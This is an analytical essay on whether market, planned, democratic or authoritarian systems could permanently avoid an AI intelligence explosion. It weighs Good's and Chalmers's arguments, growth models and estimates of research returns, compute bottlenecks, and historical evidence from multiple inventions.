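# Can any economic or political system avoid an intelligence explosion?

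## The question and the argument for inevitability

An intelligence explosion is a period in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems improve AI, so that each improvement speeds up the next. Some writers think any society that keeps doing research will eventually have one, whether its economy is market-based or centrally planned and whether it is a democracy or a dictatorship. If they are right, politics can only hasten or delay it. Others think some combination of economic and political systems could prevent one permanently. Neither view settles whether a society should try to prevent one.

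### Good's argument

The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though later writers usually date it to 1965), he imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that far outdoes the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, this machine would be better at it than people are. It could design a machine better than itself, and its successor could do the same. Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow. He was in favour of this, and opened the article by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early.

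Writers today usually distinguish two levels of AI. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Superintelligence is an AI system that far exceeds people in virtually all intellectual work, which is roughly what Good had in mind. An intelligence explosion would be rapid progress from AGI to superintelligence. It could also start before AGI, because a system that was very good at AI research but poor at most other things could set it off.

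"Unquestionably" was too strong. The philosopher David Chalmers went through the argument step by step in *The Singularity* (2010) and found that it rests on what he calls a proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence always brings a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. That claim could be false. If a 10 percent gain in one generation of machines allows only a 5 percent gain in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on, intelligence levels off about 21 percent above its starting point, without an explosion.

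Another worry is that "intelligence" may not be a single thing that a machine could have more of. Chalmers has a good answer, which is that the argument requires only two things. There must be some ability, possibly programming, that helps a system build other systems with more of that ability, and gains in it must come with gains in the other capacities people care about, such as doing science.

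Chalmers also qualified his conclusion, saying that superintelligence will come "absent defeaters", and the defeaters he listed are disasters, disinclination and active prevention. A society that does not want superintelligence, or that stops people from building it, is therefore not a counterexample to his conclusion. The claim of inevitability is stronger, because it implies that disinclination and prevention always give way in the end. Good's reasoning about machines designing machines cannot establish that without further claims about economics, war and politics.

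### What counts as an explosion

Definitions of an intelligence explosion differ in whether they emphasize its outcome or its pace. Salamon and Bostrom (2011), in *The Intelligence Explosion*, define it as a chain of events that leads fairly rapidly from human-comparable AI to systems far beyond humanity as a whole. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, define it as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. Both definitions assume a loop in which AI improves AI, and this loop distinguishes an explosion from three other things that resemble it.

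Fast economic growth and an intelligence explosion can each happen without the other. In *The Future of Humanity*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2009) calculated that if growth continued at the pace of the previous half-century, the world would be seven times richer by 2050 and almost fifty times richer by 2100. That growth would not require machines to design other machines. Conversely, Chan and colleagues point out that even superhuman AI might not speed up technology in general very much, because experiments, supply chains and regulation take time. An explosion could therefore run for a while inside a few data centres and barely show in the national accounts. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues for much larger effects, with a century of technological progress in under ten years followed by explosive industrial expansion. Those effects would be consequences of the loop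 in which machines design better machines, but the loop could occur without them.

AI that helps human researchers is not an intelligence explosion either. Chan and colleagues report that AI systems already write most of the code inside the companies that build them. But those companies also keep buying chips and hiring people, which alone could speed up progress. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) offers a usable test: would AI progress keep accelerating with no growth in computing hardware or the number of human researchers? *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes research assistance from sustained improvement that needs little human direction. The terms can be confusing because some authors use "recursive self-improvement" for everything from a coding assistant to full automation.

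The remaining case is biology. People could breed or edit their children for intelligence, and the cleverer children could find better ways of doing it. The reading list of the EA Forum's *Intelligence explosion* includes a 2012 chapter by David Pearce on such a "biointelligence explosion". A society that bans thinking machines and enhances human intelligence this way avoids an intelligence explosion by definition, for as long as the ban holds, because no AI system is doing the improving.

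The biological loop would also be less explosive. Each cycle takes as long as a child needs to grow up and become a researcher, perhaps 25 years. The philosopher Toby Ord shows in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that progress cannot grow without bound in a finite time if the length of the cycle stays fixed, however large the gain from each one. Chalmers notes that brains are limited in speed and perhaps in architecture, and he suspects that enhancement with a biological core is "at best a first stage".

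If a society bans intelligent machines but breeds people for intelligence, its researchers become more capable of building the banned machines, so the ban has to grow stronger as the population becomes more intelligent. Such a society would probably delay an intelligence explosion for less time than one that only bans machines. Brain implants complicate its position further, because Chalmers counts a person with nonbiological parts in their thinking as an artificial system, and a sufficiently intelligent one as AI above the human level.

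### "System", "eventually", and the difference between delay and avoidance

A "system" is the set of rules by which a society decides what to produce, what to research and who gets to decide. Examples are central planning and a market economy under an elected government. A system can cover one country or the whole world, and for this question that difference may matter more than ideology. A country that abstains prevents an explosion inside its own borders, but it still has to live with one that happens elsewhere. To avoid an explosion, a system therefore has to keep one from happening anywhere in the civilisation, either by covering everyone or by surviving as an example that everyone follows.

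The claim that an intelligence explosion will eventually happen has no deadline. Good expected his machine by 2000, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote in 1996 that the explosion would come by 2021. Both dates passed without one. The forecasts were wrong, but that doesn't refute the claim. No observation at any date could, so anyone who wants to test it has to test the reasons behind it.

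Avoiding an intelligence explosion means that it never happens while the civilisation lasts, whereas delaying it only changes the date. A ban that holds for three hundred years and then lapses is a delay, though the people who lived under it may have been glad of it. Bostrom poses a useful question to people who doubt that radical technologies will come: do they doubt that the technologies are possible, or only that they will come soon? A technology that seems unlikely within fifty years may seem likely within ten thousand.

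On a strict reading of the definition, a civilisation that destroys itself before it builds the machines has avoided an intelligence explosion, though this is not what people looking for a way to avoid one have in mind.

### The five premises

The parts of the argument for inevitability come from different authors and different fields. Put together, they run like this:

1. An intelligence explosion is possible.
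2. As long as research continues, people eventually build whatever technology can achieve.
3. Economies keep research going, and they aim it at replacing labour.
4. Societies that build machine intelligence displace the societies that abstain.
5. No refusal lasts for ever.

Good's reasoning supports premise 1, but the philosopher David Thorstad disputes it, and *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) notes that many researchers reject the whole idea of an intelligence explosion. A sceptic who can refute premise 1 does not need to argue about politics.

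Premise 2 is close to Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture", the claim that if research does not effectively cease, every important basic capability that technology could provide will be obtained. Even if the conjecture is true, having a capability does not mean using it, as Bostrom (2009) says in the longer version of *The Future of Humanity*. A society could know how to build self-improving machines but not build them, or build capable machines and keep them away from AI research. The later premises therefore have to show that somebody always has both a motive to use the capability and the freedom to do so.

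Premise 3 concerns the motive. Bostrom calls technological innovation the main driver of long-term economic growth, so a society that wants growth has a lasting reason to pay for research. Employers also have a lasting reason to want machines that can do the work they now pay people to do, including research.

The support for premise 4 is historical. When one country or culture adopted policies that stopped growth, Bostrom writes, others kept developing until they could invade it or force it to reform. The exception he describes is a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top that can prevent challenges to its rule. A singleton has no outside competitor, and new surveillance technology might also protect it from revolt.

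That exception matters for premise 5, which is a claim about very long times. If a refusal has the same small chance of breaking down every year, it will almost certainly break down eventually. But if a world order became harder to overturn as it aged, that chance would shrink each year and the refusal might never break down, so premise 5 cannot rest on this argument alone.

Each escape that people have proposed denies at least one premise, and most of them then run into another.

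| Proposed escape | Premise it denies | What it still has to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Machines hit steep diminishing returns when they improve machines | 1 | Nothing, if it is true |
| A planned economy or authoritarian state holds research back | 3 | Rivals that do not (4), and its own later rulers (5) |
| An economy stops growing, by choice or through decline | 3, and the condition in 2 if research stops too | Rivals that still grow (4), and recovery (5) |
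| One society abstains while others compete | 4 | An explosion elsewhere, and its own later generations (5) |
| The whole world bans the technology | 2, since people could build it and never do | Cheating (4), and the ban's own lifespan (5) |
| A permanent world government forbids it | 5 | Whether any government can be permanent |

Denying a premise is therefore not enough. A planned economy might have no incentive to replace its workers, which would make premise 3 false of it, but the argument still holds if a neighbouring market economy has that incentive. A country that escapes alone has to keep doing so despite what its neighbours do, and even a worldwide escape has to last.

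### How research effort turns into technology

Premises 1 and 3 depend on how much technology a given amount of research produces. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020) write economic growth as research productivity multiplied by the number of researchers. Growth can therefore stay level while productivity falls, if the number of researchers rises enough. For example, the density of transistors on a computer chip has doubled about every two years for decades, but they found that each doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s.

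The idea production function puts this into symbols:

g = θ·S^λ·A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, g is its growth rate, S is research effort, and θ is a constant for research productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1. When it is below 1, doubling the number of people working at the same time less than doubles what they get done, because researchers get in each other's way. The exponent β is above 0 and measures how fast ideas get harder to find. Ord traces this form of the theory to the economist Charles Jones, who introduced it in 1995.

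If λ and β are both 1, doubling research effort doubles the growth rate, and doubling the level of technology halves it. Suppose technology grows at 2 percent a year. Once it has doubled, the same number of researchers can produce only 1 percent growth, and getting back to 2 percent takes twice as many. Sustaining progress in chip density required a much smaller increase in effort. Between the early 1970s and the mid-2010s, density doubled about twenty times, while the research effort behind each doubling itself doubled a little over four times. If λ is 1, β is roughly 0.2 for chips.

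Now let research effort grow at a steady rate n. Extra effort pushes g up by a proportion λn each year, and harder ideas push it down by a proportion βg. The growth rate of g is the difference:

λn − βg

When g is high the second term is larger and g falls. When g is low it rises. It settles where the two terms cancel, at

g = λn/β

If research effort grows at 4 percent a year, λ is 1 and β is 2, technology eventually grows at 2 percent a year. Jones (2022) states the same result in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, where long-run growth equals the degree of increasing returns multiplied by the growth rate of research effort. That growth rate is modest for human researchers, at under 5 percent a year worldwide according to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*.

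The formula contains the growth rate of the research effort but not its size, so in this model doing less research only delays technology. Suppose a world permanently cuts its research effort to half of what it would have been, and the effort still grows at 4 percent a year. Effort returns to its former level after about 17 years and then follows its old path 17 years late. In the long run, technology is also delayed by about 17 years.

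Holding research effort constant slows technology more, because n is then zero and the growth rate falls towards zero in the long run. But technology still accumulates. If λ and β are 1 and growth starts at 2 percent a year, the first doubling takes 50 years, the second 100 and the third 200. Technology eventually passes any fixed level, including the level at which AGI becomes possible, if there is one.

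The argument so far treats research effort, S, as the work of people. Jones mentions that AI could, in the longer term, augment or even replace human researchers. Research effort would then rise with the level of technology, because better AI systems would do more research. Each advance would still make the next idea harder to find, but it would also increase the effort going into finding it. With computing hardware held fixed, which effect is stronger depends on whether λ/β is above or below 1.

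## Whether AI research done by AI would speed itself up

Whether an intelligence explosion is possible (premise 1) depends on whether better AI adds to research effort quickly enough to make up for ideas getting harder to find.

### When the loop accelerates

Suppose AI systems do all AI research on a fixed stock of chips. If software becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Research effort S is then proportional to the level of software A. Writing S = kA in the idea production function gives

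g = θ·(kA)^λ·A^(−β) = θ·k^λ·A^(λ−β)

Only A changes on the right-hand side, so the growth rate g rises with A only if λ is larger than β. This is the case when the returns to research, r = λ/β, exceed 1. Software improves at a steady percentage rate if r equals 1, and its growth slows if r is below 1.

Each doubling of A multiplies g by 2^(λ−β), so the next doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the last. If λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, r is 1.2 and each doubling takes about 0.93 times as long as the one before. Adding up all the doublings gives a finite total:

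1 + 0.933 + 0.933² + … = 1/(1 − 0.933) ≈ 15

An unlimited number of doublings would take only about 15 times as long as the first one. If the first takes six months, the first ten (a thousandfold improvement) take a little under four years, the next ten take half as long, and the total is about seven and a half years. Nothing real becomes infinite, so the process would continue until some limit that the equation leaves out stopped it.

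If λ is 0.4 and β is still 0.5, r is 0.8 and each doubling takes 1.07 times as long as the last. The first ten doublings take about seven years and the next ten take fourteen. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, call this a "fizzle", but progress can still be fast for a while. In one of their examples, r is only 0.7 and the first doubling takes a month, yet software improves about thirtyfold in a year. A civilisation with r below 1 would avoid an intelligence explosion but might well still reach superintelligence, more slowly.

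Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The number of AI researchers doubles along with the software, so a doubling that takes 0.93 times as long as the one before uses about 1.87 times as much work. In the slower case it uses 2.14 times as much. Growth accelerates as long as each doubling takes less than twice the work of the one before. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) makes the same point more generally, that progress can speed up in calendar time even while every improvement takes more work than the last. Evidence that ideas are getting harder to find therefore doesn't rule out an explosion unless it shows that they are getting harder fast enough to keep growth from accelerating.

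### Estimates of r

Researchers can estimate r before research is automated. Long-run software growth is λn/β, where n is the growth rate of research effort, so dividing the growth rate of software by n gives r.

Eth and Davidson collected estimates of this kind, mostly from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. The most relevant one covers image recognition from 2012 to 2022, when the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every nine months. Epoch measured research effort by counting people who published in the field. Its median estimate of r was 1.4, with a 90 percent range from 0.8 to 2.4.

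| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (use of data) | 1.6 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Solvers for logical satisfiability problems | 3.5 |

Of the fields measured, only image recognition and reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, rely on the deep learning behind today's AI, and the reinforcement learning figure measures savings in data, not computing power. Eth and Davidson then adjusted for factors left out of the estimates. They thought improvements made after training might double r and new capabilities might double it again, so their best guess was roughly 1 to 4. But all the data come from years when researchers also had a growing supply of chips, so for fixed hardware they cut the range to roughly 0.5 to 2. They put the chance of a software-only explosion at 30 to 60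 percent, provided that AI can do all AI research and people do not intervene. These adjustments are informed guesses, and any one of them could move r across 1.

Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill later studied three areas of AI research, and their central estimates of r ran from 1.2 to 1.9. Chan and colleagues, including Eth and Davidson, calculate that if r stayed in that range and no bottleneck emerged, AI progress would be ten times faster than today within about 18 months. But according to a summary of their post, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, Ho and Whitfill consider the data weak and the models misspecified, and they think targeted experiments would do more to settle the matter.

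Figures for current language models are no more certain. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year while research inputs also triple, which puts r at exactly 1. But it also cites estimates that efficiency grows tenfold a year when all kinds of improvement are counted, and 2.5-fold for the initial training of the largest models. If research inputs still triple, these estimates would give an r of about 2.1 and 0.8 respectively, so whether the model predicts an explosion depends on which published growth rate is used.

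### Chips, stubborn tasks and time

The simple equation leaves out the computing power that research uses. AI researchers have to test their ideas on chips, and a million of them sharing a fixed number of chips might spend most of their time waiting for results.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, express this with the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily thinking can replace computing power in research. If σ is above 1, more thinking can make up for fewer experiments, and the condition for acceleration is still that λ exceeds β. If σ is below 1, additional researchers contribute less and less until computing power limits the pace of research. Growth could then keep accelerating only if ideas became easier to find as technology advanced (a negative β), which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

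Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to wages over that decade, and the companies bought far more of it per employee. This gave a σ of 2.58, which suggested that thought and computing power were easy to substitute for each other. But the largest AI models also grew enormously. If an experiment is informative only when its model is close to that size, researchers need a certain number of large experiments, however cheap each calculation has become. When Whitfill and Wu allowed for this, their estimate of σ fell to about zero, which would mean that extra thought achieves nothing without extra experiments.

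The data cannot show which version is right. There are only 27 observations, and the analysis had to assume that every company in every year used one-third as much computing power for research as for training. That ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite a later estimate that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs. A wrong ratio would matter little if the true one stayed constant for a decade, but nobody knows whether it did.

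Eth and Davidson think AI researchers could find ways around a shortage of chips. They could catch mistakes before running an experiment, stop unpromising experiments early and learn more from small models. OpenAI, for example, predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power. But Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that past algorithmic advances have helped large training runs much more than small ones. In an extreme version of their model, better algorithms stop helping once they outgrow the available computing power. They also suggest that past advances may have favored large runs because companies that expected more chips every year had little reason to look for algorithms that work well with few.

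Tasks that AI cannot do are another possible bottleneck. If people still had to do a tenth of the work at their present speed, research could never go more than ten times faster, even if AI did the rest instantly. Programmers call this Amdahl's law, and Anthropic has already run into it. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that as the company's AI model, Claude, writes more code, human review has become the constraint.

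Whether AI research would speed itself up depends heavily on whether the human share of the work is fixed. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* models research as many tasks that all have to get done. In this model, gains in efficiency only allow more copies of an AI system to run on the same tasks, whereas gains in capability reduce the number of tasks that need people. Chan and colleagues cite theoretical work by Davidson and others in which an explosion can happen despite bottlenecks from tasks that need people, if automation of both software and hardware research advances fast enough. They add that nobody has good data on which tasks will resist automation or how much those tasks would slow the rest.

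Even in the parts of research that AI can do, there may be little left to gain. Cunningham and colleagues imagine a training process with two necessary steps, only one of which AI can improve. If each step uses half the computing power, perfecting one can at most double overall efficiency. They expect this to produce "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates for a while and then stalls until AI gets better at the other step.

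Training also takes time, currently three months or more for some models. Ord's result about fixed cycles applies, so progress cannot grow without bound in a finite time unless training runs become shorter. Eth and Davidson think the runs could become shorter. If the first run takes two months and each one takes three-quarters as long as the last, any number of runs fits into eight months. If each takes nine-tenths as long, any number fits into twenty months. But efficiency gains used to shorten the runs can't also be used to improve the models, so the acceleration is weaker.

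Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, accepts that AI might automate AI research but doubts that general superintelligence would soon follow, because a system gets good at solving problems only by working on them, and most of the world's problems are slow and expensive to work on. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a similar outcome by separating the narrow abilities that improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. AI systems could become extraordinary at AI research and mathematics while making little difference to medicine or management. That would still be an intelligence explosion, but it would not lead to superintelligence, at least at first.

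### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024) is the best-known philosophical case against premise 1. He argues that good ideas become harder to find, that a single bottleneck can hold back an otherwise fast process, and that physical limits eventually end any period of rapid growth.

Whether the objection about ideas holds depends on how fast they get harder to find. Chips are the standard example, and the figures from Bloom and colleagues imply a β of only about 0.2 if λ is 1. That makes r about 5, far above the threshold. So even in the best-documented case of ideas getting harder to find, automated researchers would produce accelerating progress if their numbers kept pace with the technology.

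Software efficiency has physical limits, and Eth and Davidson accept that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches them. But these limits would prevent an explosion only if they were close to the level at which AI begins to do AI research. Eth and Davidson see no particular reason why they should be, since human intelligence was just the first on Earth to be good enough for science. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes that software could become between a million and ten million billion times more efficient after AI takes over AI research, though this range is a guess.

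Thorstad also argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. Computing power has increased exponentially for decades, but the ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line. This is true, but it depends on the scale. Adding a fixed number of rating points multiplies the odds of winning, so a straight line in ratings is an exponential curve in odds. The loop depends on how much additional research a better system can do. Cunningham and colleagues show that if r is measured in research output, the scale used for intelligence doesn't matter.

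Thorstad's remaining objection, about the burden of proof, is his strongest. People who predict extraordinary growth need extraordinary evidence, and he thinks neither Chalmers nor Bostrom supplied it. The estimates of r are an attempt to supply it. They are too uncertain to do so, but they do make the hypothesis hard to dismiss.

### What AI has contributed so far

Most of the evidence about how much AI contributes to AI research comes from companies that sell AI. Chan and colleagues quote Anthropic's claim that its AI systems wrote over 80 percent of its approved code in May 2026, up from low single digits at the start of 2025. They also quote Anthropic's index of AI-led research, which estimates that the share of research and development work AI completes with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August.

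Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) reports that the company's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day as in 2024. OpenAI says the share of its research computing used to run coding agents grew a hundredfold in six months. Willison (2026) describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on such agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

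No outsider has verified these figures, and they measure activity more than progress, since more lines of code do not necessarily mean better models. If AI did 26 percent of the work without taking up any staff time, and nothing else changed, the same staff would get only about a third more done. The share's rapid growth matters more than its current size, because a share that rose from 1 to 26 percent in five months could soon be large enough to change the pace of research.

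Cunningham and colleagues tried to compare such reports with the threshold for acceleration. They measured capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. They found that, with r equal to 1, AI progress would sustain its own acceleration if each additional point on the index raised research productivity by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when AI had no clear effect on engineers' productivity. Anthropic's staff have since reported in a survey that AI makes them about four times as productive. Compounded over 16 points, that is about 9 percent per point, which is below the threshold.

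Reaching 15 percent per point would have required a roughly ninefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues think even fourfold is very likely an overestimate. They also cite a survey in which technical workers reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain comes to only about 4 percent per point.

But this result depends on the assumed value of r. If algorithms become ten times as efficient each year, r is about 2.1 and the threshold drops to about 7 percent. Anthropic's reported gain would then exceed it, but a twofold gain would not. In a note published by METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, two of the authors call the calculation "very loose". They do not find the evidence for any single bottleneck overwhelming, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

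METR also tested whether AI agents could speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. Human contributors had already made the training 33 times faster in 82 steps. METR estimated that each further 1 percent speedup took about 16 hours of human work, or $2,500. According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, six AI models with budgets of up to $10,000 each made only small contributions. Cunningham and colleagues report that the agents found some improvements cheaply, but their progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars. This fits the model in Cunningham and Shetty's *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (2026), in which AI agents quickly find the easy improvements but cannot find the harder ones.

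The test predates OpenAI's GPT-6, so the newest systems may do better. But Chan and colleagues note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. They conclude that AI has not yet reached the threshold for an explosion but is probably getting closer, which seems right as far as the data show.

### Chip factories, robots and the long run

The analysis so far has assumed a fixed number of chips, but the world's AI computing capacity doubles about every seven months. Better AI brings in more revenue, which buys more chips, which train better AI. In the model of Cunningham and colleagues, economic loops like this one add to the software loop, and progress accelerates when their combined strength exceeds 1. Software alone would supply about 0.6, the ratio of 9 percent per point to the threshold of 15. The rest could come from more chips and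 data, although nobody has yet measured how much these contribute. Investors currently pay for much of the expansion in chips, so its pace depends partly on what they expect AI to earn later.

Chip research seems to have high returns. Eth and Davidson put r for hardware at about 5 to 7, though they warn that this may be too high because factories also improved through experience and scale. The hardware loop would run more slowly than the software loop, mainly because new factories take years to build, but it could still accelerate.

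Robots could remove another limit, the supply of human workers. As long as people have to build and operate the factories, each additional machine adds less to output than the last, because there are only so many people to work with the machines. If robots could do all of this work, including building more robots, output would be proportional to the number of machines. If output is B times the number of machines and society reinvests a share s of it, then, ignoring wear and tear, the number of machines grows at the rate s·B however many there are. Any research that raises B makes the number of machines grow faster, and more machines can support more AI research. Limited energy, land and materials would eventually slow this growth.

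Most of the bottlenecks look temporary over centuries. A chip shortage lasts only until people or robots build enough factories. Slow experiments delay progress but don't stop it. Tasks that only people can do today would be a permanent obstacle only if no machine could ever learn to do them, which would nearly mean that AGI is impossible.

To show that premise 1 fails permanently, a sceptic therefore has to show that returns would stay too low for every approach to AI, including new chips and automated factories, all the way up to the physical limits. Showing that r is below 1 for today's software is not enough. The existing evidence covers one family of methods over little more than a decade, and its central estimates of r are mostly near or above 1. Returns could still stay too low, especially if the physical limits are close, but over a long enough period an intelligence explosion looks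 more likely to be possible than not.

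## Whether every achievable technology is eventually built

An intelligence explosion could be possible but never happen, either because people never discover how to cause one or because they discover how and don't use the knowledge. Premise 2, that continued research eventually produces whatever technology can achieve, concerns the first possibility.

### The technological completion conjecture

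Bostrom's conjecture is a more exact version of premise 2. He proposes that if "scientific and technological development efforts do not effectively cease", people will obtain "all important basic capabilities that could be obtained through some possible technology". A possible technology is one that the laws of physics and the available materials allow.

The conjecture is about capabilities, not particular machines. Flight is a capability that both aeroplanes and airships provide, so a world without airships would count against the conjecture only if it had no other means of flight. Bostrom doesn't define "important" or "basic", which leaves some room for argument, but the ability to automate AI research would be important on any sensible reading.

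He describes two ways the conjecture could be false. A capability might depend on a technology that physics permits but no amount of effort could produce. Or it might depend on a technology that people could develop but never do, although they continue other research. A permanent ban on AI in a world that still studied physics and medicine could make the conjecture false in this second way. Giving up all research would not, because the conjecture applies only if research continues.

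"Effectively" turns out to matter a great deal. According to the idea production function, technology eventually passes any fixed level if research effort stays constant. This is no longer true if effort keeps shrinking. Suppose λ and β are both 1, technology starts out growing at 2 percent a year, and research effort falls by 1 percent a year. The amount of technology added each year then also falls by 1 percent a year, and all the additions together come to

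0.02/0.01 = 2

times the starting level. Technology never exceeds three times its starting level, although somebody is always doing some research. The condition therefore has to exclude a long decline in research as well as a complete stop.

### Neglected and difficult technologies

Bostrom gives two reasons why a technology would still arrive even if hardly anyone funded it. Other research might lead to the same capability indirectly, or general progress might make it so easy to develop directly that a tiny effort is enough.

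Uploading, the transfer of a human mind to a computer, is an example of an indirect route. Suppose the world banned machine learning but continued to fund medicine. Brain researchers would still want better microscopes, image processing and models of nerve cells. With good enough versions of all three, Bostrom explains, someone could scan a preserved brain in fine detail, reconstruct its network of neurons and run the reconstruction on a powerful computer. If this worked, the result would be software with a person's abilities. Anyone with enough computers could copy it in minutes or hours, and the copies could start improving the software they run on, creating the loop that the ban was supposed to prevent.

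The direct route would also get easier. If the price of computing halved every two years, roughly in line with the historical trend in chip density, a training run that costs $1 billion today would cost about $1 million in twenty years and $1,000 in forty, even without any progress in AI. The trend may well end before then, but any large fall in the price of computing would give more people the means to break a ban.

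Bostrom compares research to pouring sand into a large but finite box. Where you pour determines where the piles build up first, but if you keep pouring, the whole box fills. For technology in general, it is doubtful that the box is finite. New technologies often combine old ones, and even 100 components have more than 10^30 possible combinations, most of which people will never try. In *Are technologies inevitable*, Clancy, an economist who writes about innovation, argues that because this space is so large, small accidents could send technology down very different paths. But he adds that the size of the space matters less if only a small part of it is useful, and that inventors can probably find the same few regularities in nature by many paths. This supports Bostrom's conjecture, which covers only important basic capabilities.

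Difficulty is a more serious obstacle than neglect, but Bostrom thinks that most kinds of difficulty only cause delay. If a technology requires a long series of hard steps, people can build it given enough time, as long as each step is feasible. Difficulty blocks a technology forever only if nobody can divide the work into feasible steps. An example would be an enormously complex system that fails completely if it contains a single error, and that engineers cannot develop by trial and error or assemble from separately tested parts. To rule out a capability entirely, such barriers would have to block every route to it.

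AI seems possible to build through a series of workable steps. Developers train it by a form of trial and error, and imperfect versions work well enough for people to use and improve. The human brain is further evidence that feasible steps exist, because evolution produced it through a long series of small changes, each of which had to result in a viable animal. The brain is evidence only for steps up to the human level, but an intelligence explosion could start there.

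Bostrom's argument doesn't account for funding. If a technology takes thirty feasible steps and only the last is worth anything, nobody may ever pay for the first twenty-nine. Most AI research no longer has this problem, because companies can sell what they have built after each step. Premise 2 is therefore more likely to hold for AI than for technology in general.

### What simultaneous inventions can show

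The best-known historical evidence for premise 2 is that inventors often arrive at the same idea independently. Alexander Graham Bell filed a patent for the telephone on 14 February 1876, hours before Elisha Gray reached the patent office with his own telephone filing. (Roughly) Daily (2025) quotes the writer Brian Potter on this and similar cases, including the incandescent light bulb, which Thomas Edison and Joseph Swan both patented in 1880.

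In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of about 150 such cases in an article called "Are Inventions Inevitable?". Ogburn thought they were. *Social Change* summarises his view that the existing culture supplies the materials and concepts, and that the genius merely produces what the age has made possible. *Convergence* (Kelly 2010) reports that the psychologist Dean Simonton later combined the list with several others to study 1,546 cases.

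The sociologist Robert Merton went further and proposed that all scientific discoveries are in principle multiple, so it is the discoveries made only once that need explaining. *Classics in Historiography of Science* describes one of his examples, Henry Cavendish. Many of Cavendish's discoveries remained unknown after he died, and other scientists made them again. Merton also noticed how much scientists worry about being first. The historian John Hedley Brooke points out that people who fear being beaten to a discovery evidently believe that others are close to making it. Once a result is in print, nobody can discover it independently, so many discoveries that appear only once in the record would probably have been made again if the first result had not been published.

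But Merton thought discoveries were inevitable only under certain conditions. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963), he wrote that they become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators concentrate on the problem. His theory does not imply that people will discover what almost nobody is looking for, so a society that wants to avoid a discovery can try to direct its researchers' attention elsewhere. That might be hard, because Merton thought that developments within a science, as well as social needs, could draw attention to a problem.

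Lists of multiple discoveries cannot settle whether every achievable technology is eventually built, because they contain only inventions that somebody made. Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that the lists show multiple discovery is possible but not how common it is, because their compilers did not try to survey all ideas.

A simple model shows how much the lists could be missing. Suppose each achievable idea has, on average, one independent discoverer per generation, and discoveries happen at random. The Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent random events, then gives the following shares of ideas by number of discoverers.

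| Number of discoverers in a generation | Share of ideas within reach |
|---|---|
| None | 37% |
| One | 37% |
| Two | 18% |
| Three or more | 8% |

About 42 percent of the discoveries people made would be multiples, which would look like strong evidence of inevitability even though people would have missed more than a third of the ideas within reach. But if the search continued at the same rate, fewer than 1 percent of the ideas would remain undiscovered after five generations. In this model, people miss many discoveries in the short run but hardly any in the long run, as premise 2 implies.

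The model assumes that people look equally hard for every idea. If there were just as many other ideas that nobody looked for, half of all ideas would remain undiscovered even after five generations. Counting multiple discoveries could not reveal whether such ideas exist, because they would never appear in the historical record. But people are clearly looking for AI, so this problem weakens the general conjecture more than it weakens the argument about AI.

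The discoverers on the lists were also less independent than they seem. *Measure for Measure* notes that researchers who have never met still share their field's background knowledge, and that there could be unexplored branches of science that work just as well, such as a physics without quarks. Bell and Gray lived in the same country and knew the same telegraph technology. Their race to the patent office shows that the telephone was likely once a society had reached that point, but it is weak evidence that every society would reach it.

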